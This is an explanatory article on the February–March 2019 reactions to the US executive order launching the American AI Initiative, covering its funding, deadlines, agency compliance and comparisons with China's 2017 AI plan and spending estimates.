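# Reactions to the American AI Initiative executive order, February to March 2019

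## The order and how it was announced

On February 11, 2019, President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 13859, "Maintaining American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence". The order launched the American AI Initiative, the first plan that the White House presented as a government-wide strategy for artificial intelligence (AI). Most of the reporters, think tanks, academics and civil-liberties groups that responded over the following weeks welcomed the attention to AI. Many also complained that the order provided no new money, set no long-term milestones and contained little on ethics, and they often compared it with the plan that China's government had issued in July 2017.

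Whether the initiative was the first US AI strategy depends on whether the AI plans that Barack Obama's administration published in October 2016 count as one. *Trump Issues an American AI Initiative That’s Short on Details, Funding* (Cornillie, 2019), an analysis for Bloomberg Government, calls them a strategy too.

### What an executive order can do

An executive order is a president's written instruction to federal agencies. According to *Executive Orders* (Richards, 2021), a guide from Congress's research service, the Constitution does not mention such orders and no statute gives presidents a general power to issue them, but lawyers widely accept that the power exists. An order has the force of law only if it rests on a power that the Constitution or Congress has given the president. Within those limits, a president can use an order to set priorities, assign tasks and deadlines, and create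 committees. A later president can generally revoke the order.

Much of the practical value of an executive order lies in coordinating agencies. Richards describes a "bottom up" route to an order, in which one agency wants the entire executive branch to adopt a policy but has no authority over the others. That seems relevant to Executive Order 13859. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) drafted most of it, but OSTP is an advisory office and, unlike the president, cannot tell the Pentagon or the Department of Energy what to do.

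Federal agencies may spend only what Congress has appropriated, meaning that Congress has passed a law letting them draw on the Treasury for a particular purpose. *Congress's Power Over Appropriations* (Stiff, 2020) explains that an agency may not spend an appropriation on something else, may not exceed it, and may move funds around only as far as Congress permits. A president who wants more AI research can therefore tell agencies to favor AI within their existing budgets, or ask Congress for more money. Trump's order used the first method. Its closing provisions make everything in it subject to available appropriations and give outsiders no right to sue if an agency fails to carry out the order.

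### The principles and the people in charge

The order, which runs to six pages in the Federal Register's *Maintaining American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2019), starts from the premise that the United States already leads the world in AI research and deployment. Its stated purpose is to keep and extend that lead. Five principles follow:

1. Drive technological breakthroughs across government, industry and academia.
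2. Develop technical standards and lower the barriers to safe testing and deployment, so that new industries can form and existing ones can adopt AI.
3. Train current and future workers to develop and apply AI.
4. Foster public trust in AI, and protect civil liberties, privacy and "American values" in its use.
5. Promote an international environment that favors American research and opens markets to American companies, while keeping critical technology away from "strategic competitors and adversarial nations".

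Six objectives turn the order's principles into work for agencies. Most follow the principles closely, but one goes further by aiming to give outside researchers wider access to federal data, models and computing power. The definitions section equates "artificial intelligence" with "the full extent of Federal investments in AI", which is circular and describes a category of government spending more than a technology.

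The order assigned coordination to the Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence, a group of senior federal officials that the administration had set up in 2018. The committee sits under the National Science and Technology Council, the cabinet-level body through which presidents coordinate science policy. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) chairs it jointly with the National Science Foundation, which funds basic research, and the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds speculative research for the Pentagon. OSTP's *Update from the National Science and Technology Council Select Committee* (2018) lists the co-chairs at the committee's second meeting, in November 2018, as Michael Kratsios, Trump's deputy assistant for technology policy; France Córdova of the National Science Foundation; and Steven Walker of DARPA.

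Under the order, these co-chairs decide which agencies have to carry it out. That is a real power for a committee whose role under its National Science and Technology Council charter is otherwise to advise, plan and encourage. The charter lists as members research and technology officials from the Commerce, Defense and Energy departments and the intelligence agencies, plus White House staff for security, budgets and science. The departments of Labor and Education have no seat, although the co-chairs may add agencies as needed. The committee seems well suited to steering research, but less obviously suited to retraining workers.

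The order also required the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees agency budgets and regulation, to write guidance for agencies that regulate uses of AI. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had to plan federal work on technical standards. The president's national security adviser had to organize a plan to protect the American advantage in AI, and all or part of the plan could be secret.

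### Why people expected a strategy

Other governments had moved earlier. Texas Public Radio's *President Trump Signs Order To Spur Artificial Intelligence* (2019) reports that eighteen countries had released national AI strategies by the end of 2018, half of them with promised funding. Marvin's PCMag article, *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing the 'American AI Initiative'*, also gives a count of eighteen but describes all of them as fully funded. Both cannot be right, and the more cautious version seems safer to rely on.

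In a May 2018 memo, Defense Secretary James Mattis also urged Trump to create a "whole of country" AI strategy and suggested a presidential commission to inspire one, according to New York Times reporting cited in MeriTalk's *Mattis Urged AI Strategy Earlier This Year, Report Says*. The White House had announced the Select Committee shortly before, on May 10, and Mattis may have seen a committee on research and development as too small an answer. The administration's public message that month was more relaxed, with Kratsios assuring more than 100 companies that it would not interfere with AI and would let the technology grow.

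Cornillie reported in *Trump's Artificial Intelligence Strategy Arrives This Spring* that Lynn Parker, OSTP's assistant director for AI, told a conference on December 4, 2018, that the strategy would appear in the spring of 2019. She also hoped to publish an updated version of the government's AI research plan, and a process for tracking the investments, in early spring. The order arrived somewhat ahead of schedule, and some of the detail that readers found missing from it belonged to a separate document that officials were still drafting.

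Two days after Parker spoke, the heads of Google, Microsoft, IBM and Qualcomm and a co-head of Oracle came to the White House for what officials called a listening session. The agenda covered AI, quantum computing, advanced manufacturing and 5G wireless networks. Ivanka Trump, the president's daughter and adviser, took a larger part in organizing it than the president, who stopped by. Fox Business' *Tech execs at White House field ideas for US dominance* (2018) reports that several participants said they discussed closer work between government and business, and that some raised the ethical use of AI. Bloomberg News' *Trump signs order prioritizing AI research spending* (2019) notes that technology leaders had also been pressing for more research money and a more focused education policy. The order addressed education directly and responded to the request for money with a change of priorities.

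The last signal before the order came in the State of the Union address on February 5, when Trump called investment in the "cutting edge industries of the future" a necessity. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy clarified in a statement during the speech that these industries included AI.

### From the briefing to the Federal Register

The announcement began on Sunday, February 10, with a background call, in which reporters may quote officials but not name them. Officials gave reporters a summary of the order but did not release a final text, as Axios' *Trump to lay out an AI plan* (2019) noted.

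On the call, a senior official said that the initiative had no specific funding and called for better tracking of what agencies spend on AI research, according to a Reuters report in China Daily, *Trump administration unveils order to prioritize and promote AI* (2019). WNEP, a Pennsylvania television station, reported the questions in more detail. Asked about workers who might lose their jobs, the official pointed to existing programs such as apprenticeships. Asked about Chinese theft of American inventions, the official said that this order did not cover intellectual property. Asked about working with China on AI, the official said that China belongs to the G20, which had taken up the subject.

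On Monday morning OSTP published a short summary. Kratsios argued for the initiative in an article for Wired, where he attributed America's lead to its long support for basic research and wrote of "winning the race for AI". He said that agencies would develop AI research budgets to support their core missions. SiliconANGLE's *Trump to sign executive order aimed at boosting AI development in the US* (2019) suggests that reporters were still waiting for the signature at 3:25 that afternoon. Trump signed the order in the Oval Office, and the Associated Press had reported it by 4:15.

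Kahn (2019), in *Document*, posted the full text of the order and the White House summary on the legal site Lawfare at 5:55 p.m. on Monday, so anyone could check claims against the order from that evening. The Federal Register, the government's official journal, printed the same text on Thursday, February 14.

For most of the first day, though, reporters had only the summary, the White House's *Accelerating America's Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2019). Its five headings differ from the order's five principles, and many news stories took their "five pillars" from these headings. Access to data and computing has its own heading, while public trust and civil liberties, which are the subject of one of the order's principles, appear only as phrases under other headings. Marvin made a larger error, quoting as a bullet point in the order a sentence about people who "illicitly acquire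 America's hard-earned intellectual property". The order doesn't contain that sentence or the term "intellectual property". The line most likely came from one of the White House's handouts.

Two versions of a running Associated Press (2019) report show that the main complaint about the order took shape early. In the midnight version, a senior official says that the plan has no funding details and that appropriating money is up to Congress. The 4:15 p.m. version, written after the signing, repeats both points in nearly the same words. It adds a remark that the order is "short on details" and a critic's objection that it does too little for displaced workers.

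The complaint about money began with the briefing. Officials themselves had supplied the fact behind it, and nothing in the order's text could have changed that fact. Axios also called the order "light on details" before any reporter had a final text to read, and Nextgov's *White House Unveils a National Artificial Intelligence Initiative* (2019) still called details "sparse" after the signing. But the full order assigns tasks to named offices with due dates, which the summary leaves out. Early verdicts on the order's level of detail therefore deserve less weight than those from people who had read it.

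### A mixed reception

Cornillie summed up the response as "mixed reviews": experts in industry and policy applauded the start of a national conversation about AI, but many worried that the strategy did not go far enough. Republicans in Congress were warmer. Representative Pete Olson of Texas, who co-chaired the congressional AI caucus, tweeted on the day of the signing that he was "encouraged" to see the president recognize AI's impact (CIO Dive, 2019). He added that investing heavily in AI was an investment in national security, competitiveness and the country's future. The order did recognize AI's impact, but Congress would have to vote for the heavy investment.

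Senator Mark Warner of Virginia, a Democrat, saw several positive steps in the order but warned of a "laissez-faire approach" that could overlook misuse of AI, The Washington Times (2019) reported.

A day later, the business journalist Adam Lashinsky published the most scornful response, a Fortune column titled *President Trump’s A.I. Plan Is Management Consultant Fluff* (Lashinsky, 2019). He wrote that he had read the document and still wasn't sure what it was about. Others had noticed that it gave no dollar figures, he wrote, but it also had little substance. In his view, Trump had attached a buzzword to work already under way and called it progress. He doubted that the country needed an AI policy at all, since agencies can set standards, fund education and share data without an executive order. He argued that presidents who are serious about a national goal create institutions, such as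 DARPA, which was founded under Dwight Eisenhower.

Some of Lashinsky's criticism is careless. He reduced the sixth objective to having an "action plan" and ended by wondering whether that plan might produce another DARPA, but the plan is meant to protect American technology from foreign rivals. His charge of relabeling is stronger. Cornillie, who read the order more carefully, also found that some of the directives restated policies already underway, including work on open data that dated back to the Obama years.

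Agencies could act without an order, but they would not necessarily do so. Steve Harris, a senior vice president at the government contractor Dell EMC Federal, told Bloomberg Government that for every agency making progress on AI there were others that did not "feel empowered". He thought that funding and a mandate for technology chiefs and program managers to invest were both critical. A president can issue such a mandate without Congress. Harris had an interest in the matter, since his company sells computers to those agencies.

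## The complaints about money, deadlines and follow-through

Section 4 of the White House's *Executive Order 13859* (2019) requires the heads of agencies that perform or fund research and development (R&D) to consider AI a priority and reflect this in their budget proposals from fiscal year 2020 onward. They "shall budget an amount for AI R&D that is appropriate for this prioritization". The section doesn't specify a sum, a share of an agency's budget or a minimum increase, so an agency head who thought current spending was already appropriate could comply without changing it.

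The rest of Section 4 requires agencies to send OMB and OSTP their plans for prioritizing AI each year. Within 90 days after Congress passes their appropriations, they must also list the programs concerned and estimate what each will spend on AI. In February 2019, as Cornillie noted, the government had not yet released any estimate of its agencies' annual investment in AI, so even basic figures would be new.

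### Calls for new money

On the afternoon of the signing, Vanian (2019) asked Tae Wan Kim of Carnegie Mellon University why the missing funding figure mattered. In *Trump's Artificial Intelligence Initiative Needs to Show Us the Money*, Kim said that researchers look for specific sums in government AI proposals because these indicate whether grants may become available. Amir Husain, who ran the AI developer SparkCognition, complained to Bloomberg Government that there was "not a mention of a single cent in new funding".

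In *Assessing Trump's artificial intelligence executive order*, Darrell West of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, welcomed the plans for data, digital infrastructure and training, but wrote that without additional funding the initiative "likely will fall flat". He cited as a precedent the administration's effort against the opioid crisis, which he thought had begun with fanfare but shown little impact.

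West's prediction seems more plausible for some parts of the order than for others. Agencies already pay for the staff time needed to write a standards plan or regulatory guidance, but research grants and retraining cost a lot more. Tess Posner, who ran the education nonprofit AI4ALL, said that standards, teaching resources and career pathways would all need new funding (Herold, 2019, *Trump Calls for New AI Workforce-Development Efforts, But Offers No New Money*).

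Daniel Castro, director of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that favors rapid adoption of AI, supported the order, although he also asked for money and news stories quoted him alongside the critics. He welcomed the initiative and said it would help the United States keep pace with China. He added that it would have to do more than reprogram existing funds to be "transformative", and that the administration should ask Congress for significant increases. He also wanted light regulation, faster adoption of AI within government and no export restrictions on the technology. His opposition to export restrictions is hard to reconcile with the order's plan to protect American AI from foreign rivals, since export controls are an obvious way to do so.

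Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a defense think tank, worried that money for AI would come from other science. In CNAS's *White House AI Executive Order and DoD AI Strategy* (2019), he praised the national attention to AI and said the White House would have to follow through with more federal research funding. He wrote that "cannibalizing other science funding is not an adequate solution" and would harm American competitiveness in the long run. But if an agency's total budget stays fixed, it can spend more on AI only by taking money from other work.

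The American Action Forum's *What's in the New Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence?* (2019) suggests that such a shift of money toward AI would be an improvement if total research spending is about right but the mix of technologies is wrong. This is a fair point, but somebody would have to work out which research is worth less than AI, and the order gives agencies no method for doing so.

A few people thought the critics were asking too much of the document. Kara Frederick, also at CNAS, found the order "slim on the details, but that's okay", because it served to signal where the country should focus investment. Hajela gave the fullest defense in *What critics get wrong about the 'American AI Initiative'*. He argued that the space race had needed huge government commitments, whereas private money was already pouring into AI. Venture capital funding of AI companies had risen 72 percent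 in 2018, to $9.3 billion. He also pointed out that the order tells agencies to reflect AI's priority in their budget proposals, and thought presidential attention might lead an investor to choose an AI startup over one in another field.

Sujai Hajela was chief executive of Mist, an AI company, so he stood to gain from investors' enthusiasm. His figures weaken the claim that American AI as a whole was short of money. But they provide little evidence about university research, which Scharre and Castro had in mind, because venture capital mostly doesn't fund it.

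### What a president can do without Congress

The administration responded to the complaint at the advance briefing by saying that Congress appropriates money. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, made a similar legal argument in *President Trump and the Myth of American AI*, published by JURIST on March 22. He wrote that presidents can dismiss the heads of most agencies but generally cannot force agencies to adopt particular policies, because Congress created the agencies and they are bound by its statutes. He thought this was why the order is full of phrases like "as appropriate". Any significant investment in AI research, he added, would have to come from Congress.

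Calo did not think this excused the order, which he called "mostly rhetoric". He agreed that AI should be a national priority, but would have started by building agencies' own expertise and refusing to buy AI systems that the government could not audit.

The day after the signing, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) published *The American AI Initiative*, in which CSIS's William Carter argued that the White House can direct departments to put funds and staff into AI without new legislation. If the administration could find $5 billion for a border wall without Congress, he wrote, it could surely find a few billion for AI.

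Calo and Carter disagree less than they seem to. Calo accepted that agencies like the National Science Foundation (NSF) have some discretion and could in theory direct certain resources to AI. Carter is right that a president can press them to use that discretion. But "a few billion" looks unrealistic, because the administration requested less than $1 billion for civilian AI research in 2020.

Castro wanted the president to ask Congress for more money, and neither the administration's reply nor Calo's argument addresses that. Presidents send Congress a budget request every year, and Trump was free to include a large increase for AI in the next one, which went to Congress in March 2019, a month after he signed the order. Mark Muro of Brookings told Herold that the order would work mainly as a "signaling mechanism to Congress".

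### The budget request of March 2019

The White House's *Research and Development* (2019), a chapter of the budget request, does list about $850 million for the initiative at four civilian agencies: the Department of Energy, the National Institutes of Health, NIST and NSF. The Pentagon's money was separate and included $927 million for its new Joint Artificial Intelligence Center and an image recognition project, according to *Trump Again Seeks Sweeping Budget Cuts to Science* (Ambrose, 2019), an analysis for the American Institute of Physics.

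It is hard to tell how much of this was new because there was no official total for earlier years. Some of the growth may also have come from labeling existing work as AI. Bloomberg Government's *Finding Artificial Intelligence Money in the Fiscal 2020 Budget* found more than 70 activities carried over from 2019 whose descriptions first mentioned AI in the 2020 request, but acknowledged that some or all of them might actually have added AI.

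The budget request that included the AI money also proposed cutting total federal R&D by 5 percent, to $134.1 billion, and basic research by 10 percent. The Pentagon's R&D would grow by about 7 percent, so the overall reduction would come entirely from civilian agencies, according to Nextgov's *Trump's 2020 Budget Would Cut Non-Defense R&D by $10 Billion* (2019).

NSF would lose 12 percent of its budget, falling from $8.08 billion to $7.10 billion. That mattered for AI because NSF pays for 85 percent of federally supported basic research in computer science at universities, according to the Computing Research Association's *NSF FY2020 Request*. *FY20 Budget Request* (Ambrose, 2019) shows that the agency's computing directorate would get $883 million, 8 percent less than in 2018. The directorate's Information and Intelligent Systems division, a main source of AI grants, would lose 10.1 percent,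 according to NSF's figures.

The order tells agencies to favor AI within existing fellowship programs. A month later, the administration also proposed cutting NSF's main graduate fellowship program by 10 percent, which would mean about 400 fewer new fellowships.

AI probably did not cause the cuts to civilian science, though the result looks much like what Scharre had warned about. Valley News reported that AI research would gain at NSF while the agency as a whole shrank. But NSF alone would lose more than the initiative's entire civilian budget, and the administration had proposed similar cuts to science in its previous two requests, before the order existed. NSF's director, France Córdova, attributed the reduction to the president's aim of shrinking the deficit by holding down nondefense spending. Amanda Hallberg Greenwell, who handled the agency's relations with Congress, described it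 as "making the math work". "Cannibalizing" is too strong a word for the 2019 request, because the administration was cutting civilian science anyway and spared AI some of the cuts.

Congress did not enact the cut. NSF's budget was $8.3 billion by February 2020, according to *FY21 Budget Request* (Ambrose, 2020).

The administration's next budget request fits Scharre's description better. It would raise NSF's AI spending by 70 percent, to over $830 million, and AI research at the Energy Department's Office of Science by 76 percent, to $125 million, according to *White House proposes big increase in A.I. and quantum spending* (Vanian, 2020). NSF's total budget would fall by 6 percent. The White House presented the request as carrying out the order's instruction to prioritize AI. West told Fortune (2020) that the first proposal had been "vague" and the new one was "a step in the right direction",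 though he still lacked details of how agencies would target the money. The order therefore led to a large funding request, but only after a year.

### Deadlines without milestones

Cornillie counted 11 directives that agencies had to carry out within 90 to 180 days. The order contains 11 time limits, nine of which run from the date of signing.

| Section | Who had to act | Task | Due |
|---|---|---|---|
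| 5(a)(i) | OMB | Publish a notice inviting requests for better access to federal data and models | May 12, 2019 |
| 5(a)(i) | OMB and the Select Committee | Investigate what hinders AI researchers from using federal data and models | May 12, 2019 |
| 7(b) | Select Committee | Recommend education and workforce measures to the federal committee on science education | May 12, 2019 |
| 5(a)(ii) | OMB | Update guidance on agencies' inventories of data and source code | June 11, 2019 |
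| 8(b) | National security adviser, with other officials | Give the president a plan to protect the American advantage in AI | June 11, 2019 |
| 5(a)(iii) | Agencies | Consider ways to improve the data that AI researchers most want | August 10, 2019 |
| 5(c) | Select Committee, with the General Services Administration | Report on cloud computing for federally funded AI research | August 10, 2019 |
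| 6(a) | OMB | Issue a memo on regulating AI | August 10, 2019 |
| 6(d) | NIST | Issue a plan for federal work on technical standards | August 10, 2019 |
| 6(c) | Agencies that regulate | Review their powers over AI and submit plans for following the OMB memo | 180 days after the memo |
| 4(b)(ii) | Agencies that fund R&D | List their AI programs and estimate the spending on each | 90 days after appropriations, every year |

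The order had plenty of short-term deadlines, but Cornillie correctly pointed out that it had no long-term milestones for evaluating success. Every deadline counted from the signing fell within six months, and only annual reporting continues after that. Almost all of the tasks produce a document, and one requires agencies only to "consider" something. The order sets no target for the number of people trained, the datasets opened or the amount of research funded, so meeting every deadline would not show whether American AI was better off.

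### Who would make it happen

Carter's main doubt was about leadership. He thought highly of the order's substance and wrote that its five areas of work fit "perfectly" with a strategy his think tank had published the year before. He thought it could become the administration's most significant policy achievement. But he questioned whether OSTP, which effectively runs the coordinating committee, had the influence, the mandate and enough of the president's attention to manage dozens of offices. Without an ally close to Trump, he wrote, the strategy might have "little heft on the ground".

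West had a related worry that agencies have incentives to pursue their own vision over the White House's. He considered the Pentagon far ahead of many domestic departments, which had few people with AI skills.

Agencies met some of the order's deadlines and missed others. OMB published its data notice about two months late, in the summer of 2019. NIST issued its standards plan in August 2019, the month it was due. In September, NITRD, the program that coordinates federal computing research, responded to the order by publishing the first official summary of federal AI investment. It put the 2020 request for nondefense agencies at $973.5 million, according to Federal Budget IQ (2019). Federal News Network described this as nearly double the spending of three years before, but agencies had collected AI data only for 2020, so that comparison must rest on a rougher estimate. The White House's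 *American Artificial Intelligence Initiative* (2020), a report on the first year, claimed "critical progress". The OMB memo on regulation was then six months overdue. OMB issued the final version on November 17, 2020, some 15 months late.

*The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance* (Lawrence, Cui and Ho, 2023) provides the best evidence on what happened afterward. In late 2022 the three Stanford researchers searched public documents for evidence that agencies had met each requirement of the order and of two later measures on AI in government. They confirmed that agencies had met 39 percent of the order's requirements and found that they had missed 4 percent. They could not determine the status of the other 57 percent. Agencies may have met some of those, since they can report to the White House without telling the public. (The study's summary table prints its headings in reverse, so it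 appears to show only 4 percent confirmed, but the totals in the text support the figures given here.)

Agencies did worst on the requirement to publish plans for regulating AI. Of the 41 agencies that the researchers thought it covered, five had posted a plan by November 2022, eighteen months after the due date. The Energy Department wrote "None" in every section of its plan. The Department of Health and Human Services identified 11 statutes that let it regulate AI and four regulatory actions it planned to take.

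The figure of five in 41 may slightly understate compliance. The researchers had to estimate which agencies the order covered, because they got no answer when they asked a member of the Select Committee. Their 41 includes 19 independent regulators, over which presidents have less control. All five plans came from the other 22 agencies, but that is still fewer than a quarter of them. In a January 2025 follow-up, Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, compared the 12 percent compliance under this order with 86 percent under rules from Joe Biden's administration.

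These results support Carter and West, but two of the longest delays were inside the White House, at OMB and at the Select Committee, whose cloud computing report came about 16 months late. NIST, an ordinary agency, was on time. OMB's delay also held up the agencies' plans, which were due 180 days after its memo appeared. That put the deadline in May 2021, under a new president.

Lawrence and colleagues attribute the weak record to vague mandates and to shortages of expertise, committed leadership and staff, and they recommend that Congress pay for more technical expertise. Critics in 2019 had talked mostly about research grants, but money for people to carry out the instructions may have mattered as much. They also found that, across the two executive orders they examined, agencies more often carried out requirements that had a deadline and a specific product, which suggests that more requirements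 of this kind would have helped.

### The 2020 act and the order today

Congress took up part of the critics' agenda in the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, which became law in January 2021. According to *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office, the act requires the president to carry out a national AI initiative that includes sustained support for research, education and workforce training, and a network of research institutes. The act created an outside advisory committee and a National AI Initiative Office within OSTP to support coordination. NITRD notes that the act also requires consistent reporting of AI research spending, a practice that began under the order.

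The act partly addressed Carter's concern about OSTP's mandate, although no statute can guarantee a president's attention. Funding still depends on yearly appropriations. The duty to carry out the initiative expires in January 2031.

Executive Order 13859 appears to remain in force in 2026. GAO counted it among the sources of current federal AI requirements as of July 2025. Stanford HAI's *Tracking U.S. Executive Action on AI* marks Biden's 2023 order on AI as rescinded but does not mark the 2019 order that way.

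## The comparison with China's 2017 plan

China's State Council, the country's cabinet, released its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan on July 20, 2017. According to DigiChina's full translation, *China's 'New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan'* (2017), China aimed to be in step with the most advanced countries by 2020, to lead the world in some technologies and applications by 2025, and to become "the world's primary AI innovation center" by 2030.

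The plan also sets targets for the size of China's core AI industry and related industries. The dollar amounts below use the exchange rate in the South China Morning Post's *Is Trump's AI executive order a Sputnik moment for the US?*, which valued 1 trillion yuan at $147 billion in the week of the signing.

| Year | Core AI industry | Related industries | Laws and ethics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Over 150 billion yuan ($22 billion) | Over 1 trillion yuan ($147 billion) | First ethical norms and regulations in some areas |
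| 2025 | Over 400 billion yuan ($59 billion) | Over 5 trillion yuan ($735 billion) | First general system of AI laws and ethical norms |
| 2030 | Over 1 trillion yuan ($147 billion) | Over 10 trillion yuan ($1.5 trillion) | More comprehensive laws and norms |

The Chinese plan's chapter on resources doesn't promise any sum from the central government. It tells officials to support AI projects from existing funds and attract private capital, with the market playing the "dominant role" in allocating resources. This is similar to the American order's instruction that agencies favor AI within their budgets, although the plan also offers tax breaks to small AI companies and calls for a new national research program.

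Cornillie was right that China's plan had the long-term milestones that the order lacked, but his contrast between the two on their "investment package" was less well supported. He also reported that Beijing had pledged to increase its investment in AI research tenfold. The closest match in the plan is the target for related industries, which grows tenfold between 2020 and 2030 but measures business activity, not research investment.

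William Carter made a more defensible comparison in his CSIS commentary. He wrote that China's approach was powerful because its national strategies had driven funding and attention toward AI. A plan without a budget can do that if local governments and companies treat it as a signal of what Beijing wants.

### How an industry target became a spending figure

On the day of the signing, The New York Times' *Trump Signs Executive Order Promoting Artificial Intelligence* (2019) correctly reported that China aimed to create an industry worth $150 billion by 2030. It reported separately that two Chinese cities had promised to invest $7 billion. The $150 billion is the plan's target of 1 trillion yuan for the core industry, converted and rounded. Presumably most of it would be companies' revenue from AI products, so the government could reach the target while spending far less.

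A day later, Darrell West wrote for Brookings of "the $150 billion being committed by China over the next decade", treating an expected result as a cost. He compared it with $1.1 billion of American government investment, which made China's effort look more than a hundred times larger. Even spread over ten years, the $150 billion would be about 14 times as much annually. In *How the U.S. and China can compete and cooperate on artificial intelligence*, an account of a panel discussion that included West, Brookings also wrote that China "has committed to investing $150 billion".

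Two weeks after the signing, TechTarget's *Trump's AI executive order glosses over data privacy, funding* (2019) said, without naming a source, that China was projected to spend $15 billion over the next ten years. This might be the $150 billion figure with a zero missing, or it might refer to a fund of about $15 billion that the city of Tianjin had announced.

The figures had already begun to change in retelling before the order. At a House hearing in June 2018, Lamar Smith, who chaired the House science committee, said that "by some accounts" China was investing $7 billion in AI through 2030. This claim appears to combine the two cities' pledge with the end date of the national plan.

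West based his concern about China on research as well as spending. He cited a 2018 report from Tsinghua University in Beijing, according to which China led the world in AI papers and highly cited AI papers. But his only figure for Chinese spending, the $150 billion, was wrong.

### What the American figures measured

The American figures that commentators used were also confusing, because they measured different things. West took his $1.1 billion from congressional testimony by Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI. That figure is the federal government's unclassified investment in AI technology, but West did not say for which year.

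Cornillie put governmentwide spending on unclassified AI contracts at $592 million in fiscal 2018. That figure excludes classified work and probably also research grants to universities, which aren't contracts. Cornillie's other figure, $1.9 billion, is what the Pentagon requested for AI-related research, development and testing in fiscal 2019. It covers only one department but is more than three times the governmentwide figure for contracts. The two can't be added together, because the Pentagon pays for much of its research through contracts.

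Axios (2019) presented the $1.9 billion as growth from $1.4 billion in 2017, but still called American funding "anemic". It wrote that the American numbers "pale in comparison" to estimates for China, citing, for example, commitments of about $15 billion each from Shanghai and Tianjin, though it acknowledged that exact Chinese figures were hard to come by. Cornillie told Axios that there was no total for the US government either, because most civilian agencies did not mention AI in their 2019 budget requests.

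The order provided no new money for AI. Critics could not show how far behind China this left the United States, because they had no reliable annual total for either government's AI spending.

### What China was probably spending

A better estimate came from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a Georgetown University think tank that opened on February 28, 2019, seventeen days after the signing. Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $55 million over five years to launch it, according to the organization's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*. CSET's first director, Jason Matheny, had led the US intelligence community's research agency. Its founders do not appear to have commented publicly on the order at the time.

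In December 2019, Acharya and Arnold (2019), in *Chinese Public AI R&D Spending*, published CSET's provisional estimate for 2018. China doesn't report its AI research spending separately, so they started from the Ministry of Finance's totals for all research and estimated what share went to AI:

- **Basic research.** The ministry reported spending $9.4 billion. Acharya and Arnold searched grants from China's main funder of basic science for AI terms and checked the result against the funder's own statistics. They put AI's share at 1 to 3 percent, or $90 million to $290 million.
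- **Applied research and development.** The ministry reported $53.9 billion. They examined 594 projects in calls for proposals from a large national research program. Under a strict definition 22 of the projects concerned AI, and under a generous one 85 did. After allowing for the projects' funding, they settled on a share of 3 to 10 percent, or $1.6 billion to $5.4 billion.
- **Military research.** China doesn't publish this budget. They took $44.8 billion of science spending that the ministry had not itemized, supposed that all of it might be military and that 60 percent of it was research, and applied a share of 1 to 10 percent. This gave $300 million to $2.7 billion.

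Acharya and Arnold estimated the total at between $2.0 billion and $8.4 billion, but they had very low confidence in the exact figures and asked readers to treat them only as a rough order of magnitude. They were more confident that China was not spending tens of billions of dollars a year. Its entire reported public research budget was about $63 billion, so spending that much on AI would have meant either that AI took a huge share of the budget or that China was hiding a great deal of research.

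They also traced a claim that China would spend $70 billion on AI by 2020 to a July 2018 speech by Air Force general VeraLinn Jamieson. She had spoken of total spending on AI systems, without limiting it to research or to the government, and had not published her method. Commentators then compared her figure with the Pentagon's research budget, which is much the same mistake as West's.

Acharya and Arnold cited planned American spending for fiscal 2020 of nearly $1 billion at civilian agencies and about $4 billion at the Pentagon. The total falls in the middle of their range for China, and they concluded that China's government "probably isn't dramatically outspending" the American one. The comparison slightly favors the United States because it uses American plans for 2020 but Chinese spending in 2018.

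Excluding military spending, CSET's estimate for China is $1.7 billion to $5.7 billion, roughly two to six times the American civilian figure. Critics who worried mainly about university research could still have found some support in that gap. MIT Technology Review pointed out that most of the planned American spending was for defense, so the United States might be outspending China on military AI. But according to the South China Morning Post, a later CSET study of Chinese military contracts found that China's military could be spending as much on AI as the American military, or more.

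Even China's apparent civilian lead depends on what counts as AI. In *A Brief Examination of Chinese Government Expenditures on Artificial Intelligence R&D*, Colvin, Liu and colleagues (2020), who worked at a federally funded policy institute, applied the definition that the US government uses for its own civilian total to three Chinese funding programs. They found only $138 million of AI research in 2018, while CSET's method gives $211 million to $452 million for the same programs. The estimates differ most for the program that CSET had used for applied research, where Colvin and colleagues put AI's share at 0.7 percent.

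If that share held for all of China's applied research and development, the total would be under $400 million, compared with CSET's minimum of $1.6 billion. But Colvin and colleagues warn against extrapolating this way. They call their $138 million a lower bound and think public data cannot support a credible national total. Their caution seems justified, since the two programs with good data account for only about 10 percent of China's civilian public research.

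The big pledges from Chinese cities belong in a separate category because they are mostly for "guidance funds". A government puts some capital into such a fund, seeks much more from companies and other investors, and invests the money in businesses over several years. Colvin and colleagues considered it misleading to compare Tianjin's $15 billion with federal research spending, because the money did not appear to be annual, focused on research, centrally funded or actually spent. Shanghai's fund began operating in August 2019 with a tenth of its $15 billion target, according to Acharya and Arnold. They estimated that guidance funds invested at most $2 billion to $8 billion in AI businesses in 2018. A fair comparison would also have to count American private investment in AI companies, and they expected such a comparison to favor the United States.

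### Whether AI is a race

The order refers to "strategic competitors" but doesn't name China or call AI a race, although Kratsios had used that word in Wired. Several experts at CNAS welcomed the order's attention to strategic competition. Kara Frederick liked that it placed AI within "the great power contest where it belongs". Robert Work, a former deputy defense secretary, thought the United States was finally starting to respond to China's plan. But he complained that the order, the Pentagon's AI strategy, a new national commission and other American efforts were separate, and that the White House and Congress still had to combine them into one plan.

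Elsa Kania, who had helped translate China's plan, called the initiative critical at a time when AI was becoming a focus of strategic competition. She also valued the order's references to international collaboration, because she considered openness a core part of America's advantage.

Erik Brynjolfsson, a management professor at MIT, gave two reasons for concern in an Associated Press report by O'Brien (2019), *Trump calls for investment in artificial intelligence*. He said that other countries, especially China, were investing much more aggressively and rapidly closing the gap. He also said that China had very different values on matters such as surveillance and privacy, so Western values would need Western technological strength to support them. CSET's estimate somewhat weakens the first reason, at least as a claim about the size of public research budgets, but the second would apply even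 if the two governments spent the same amount.

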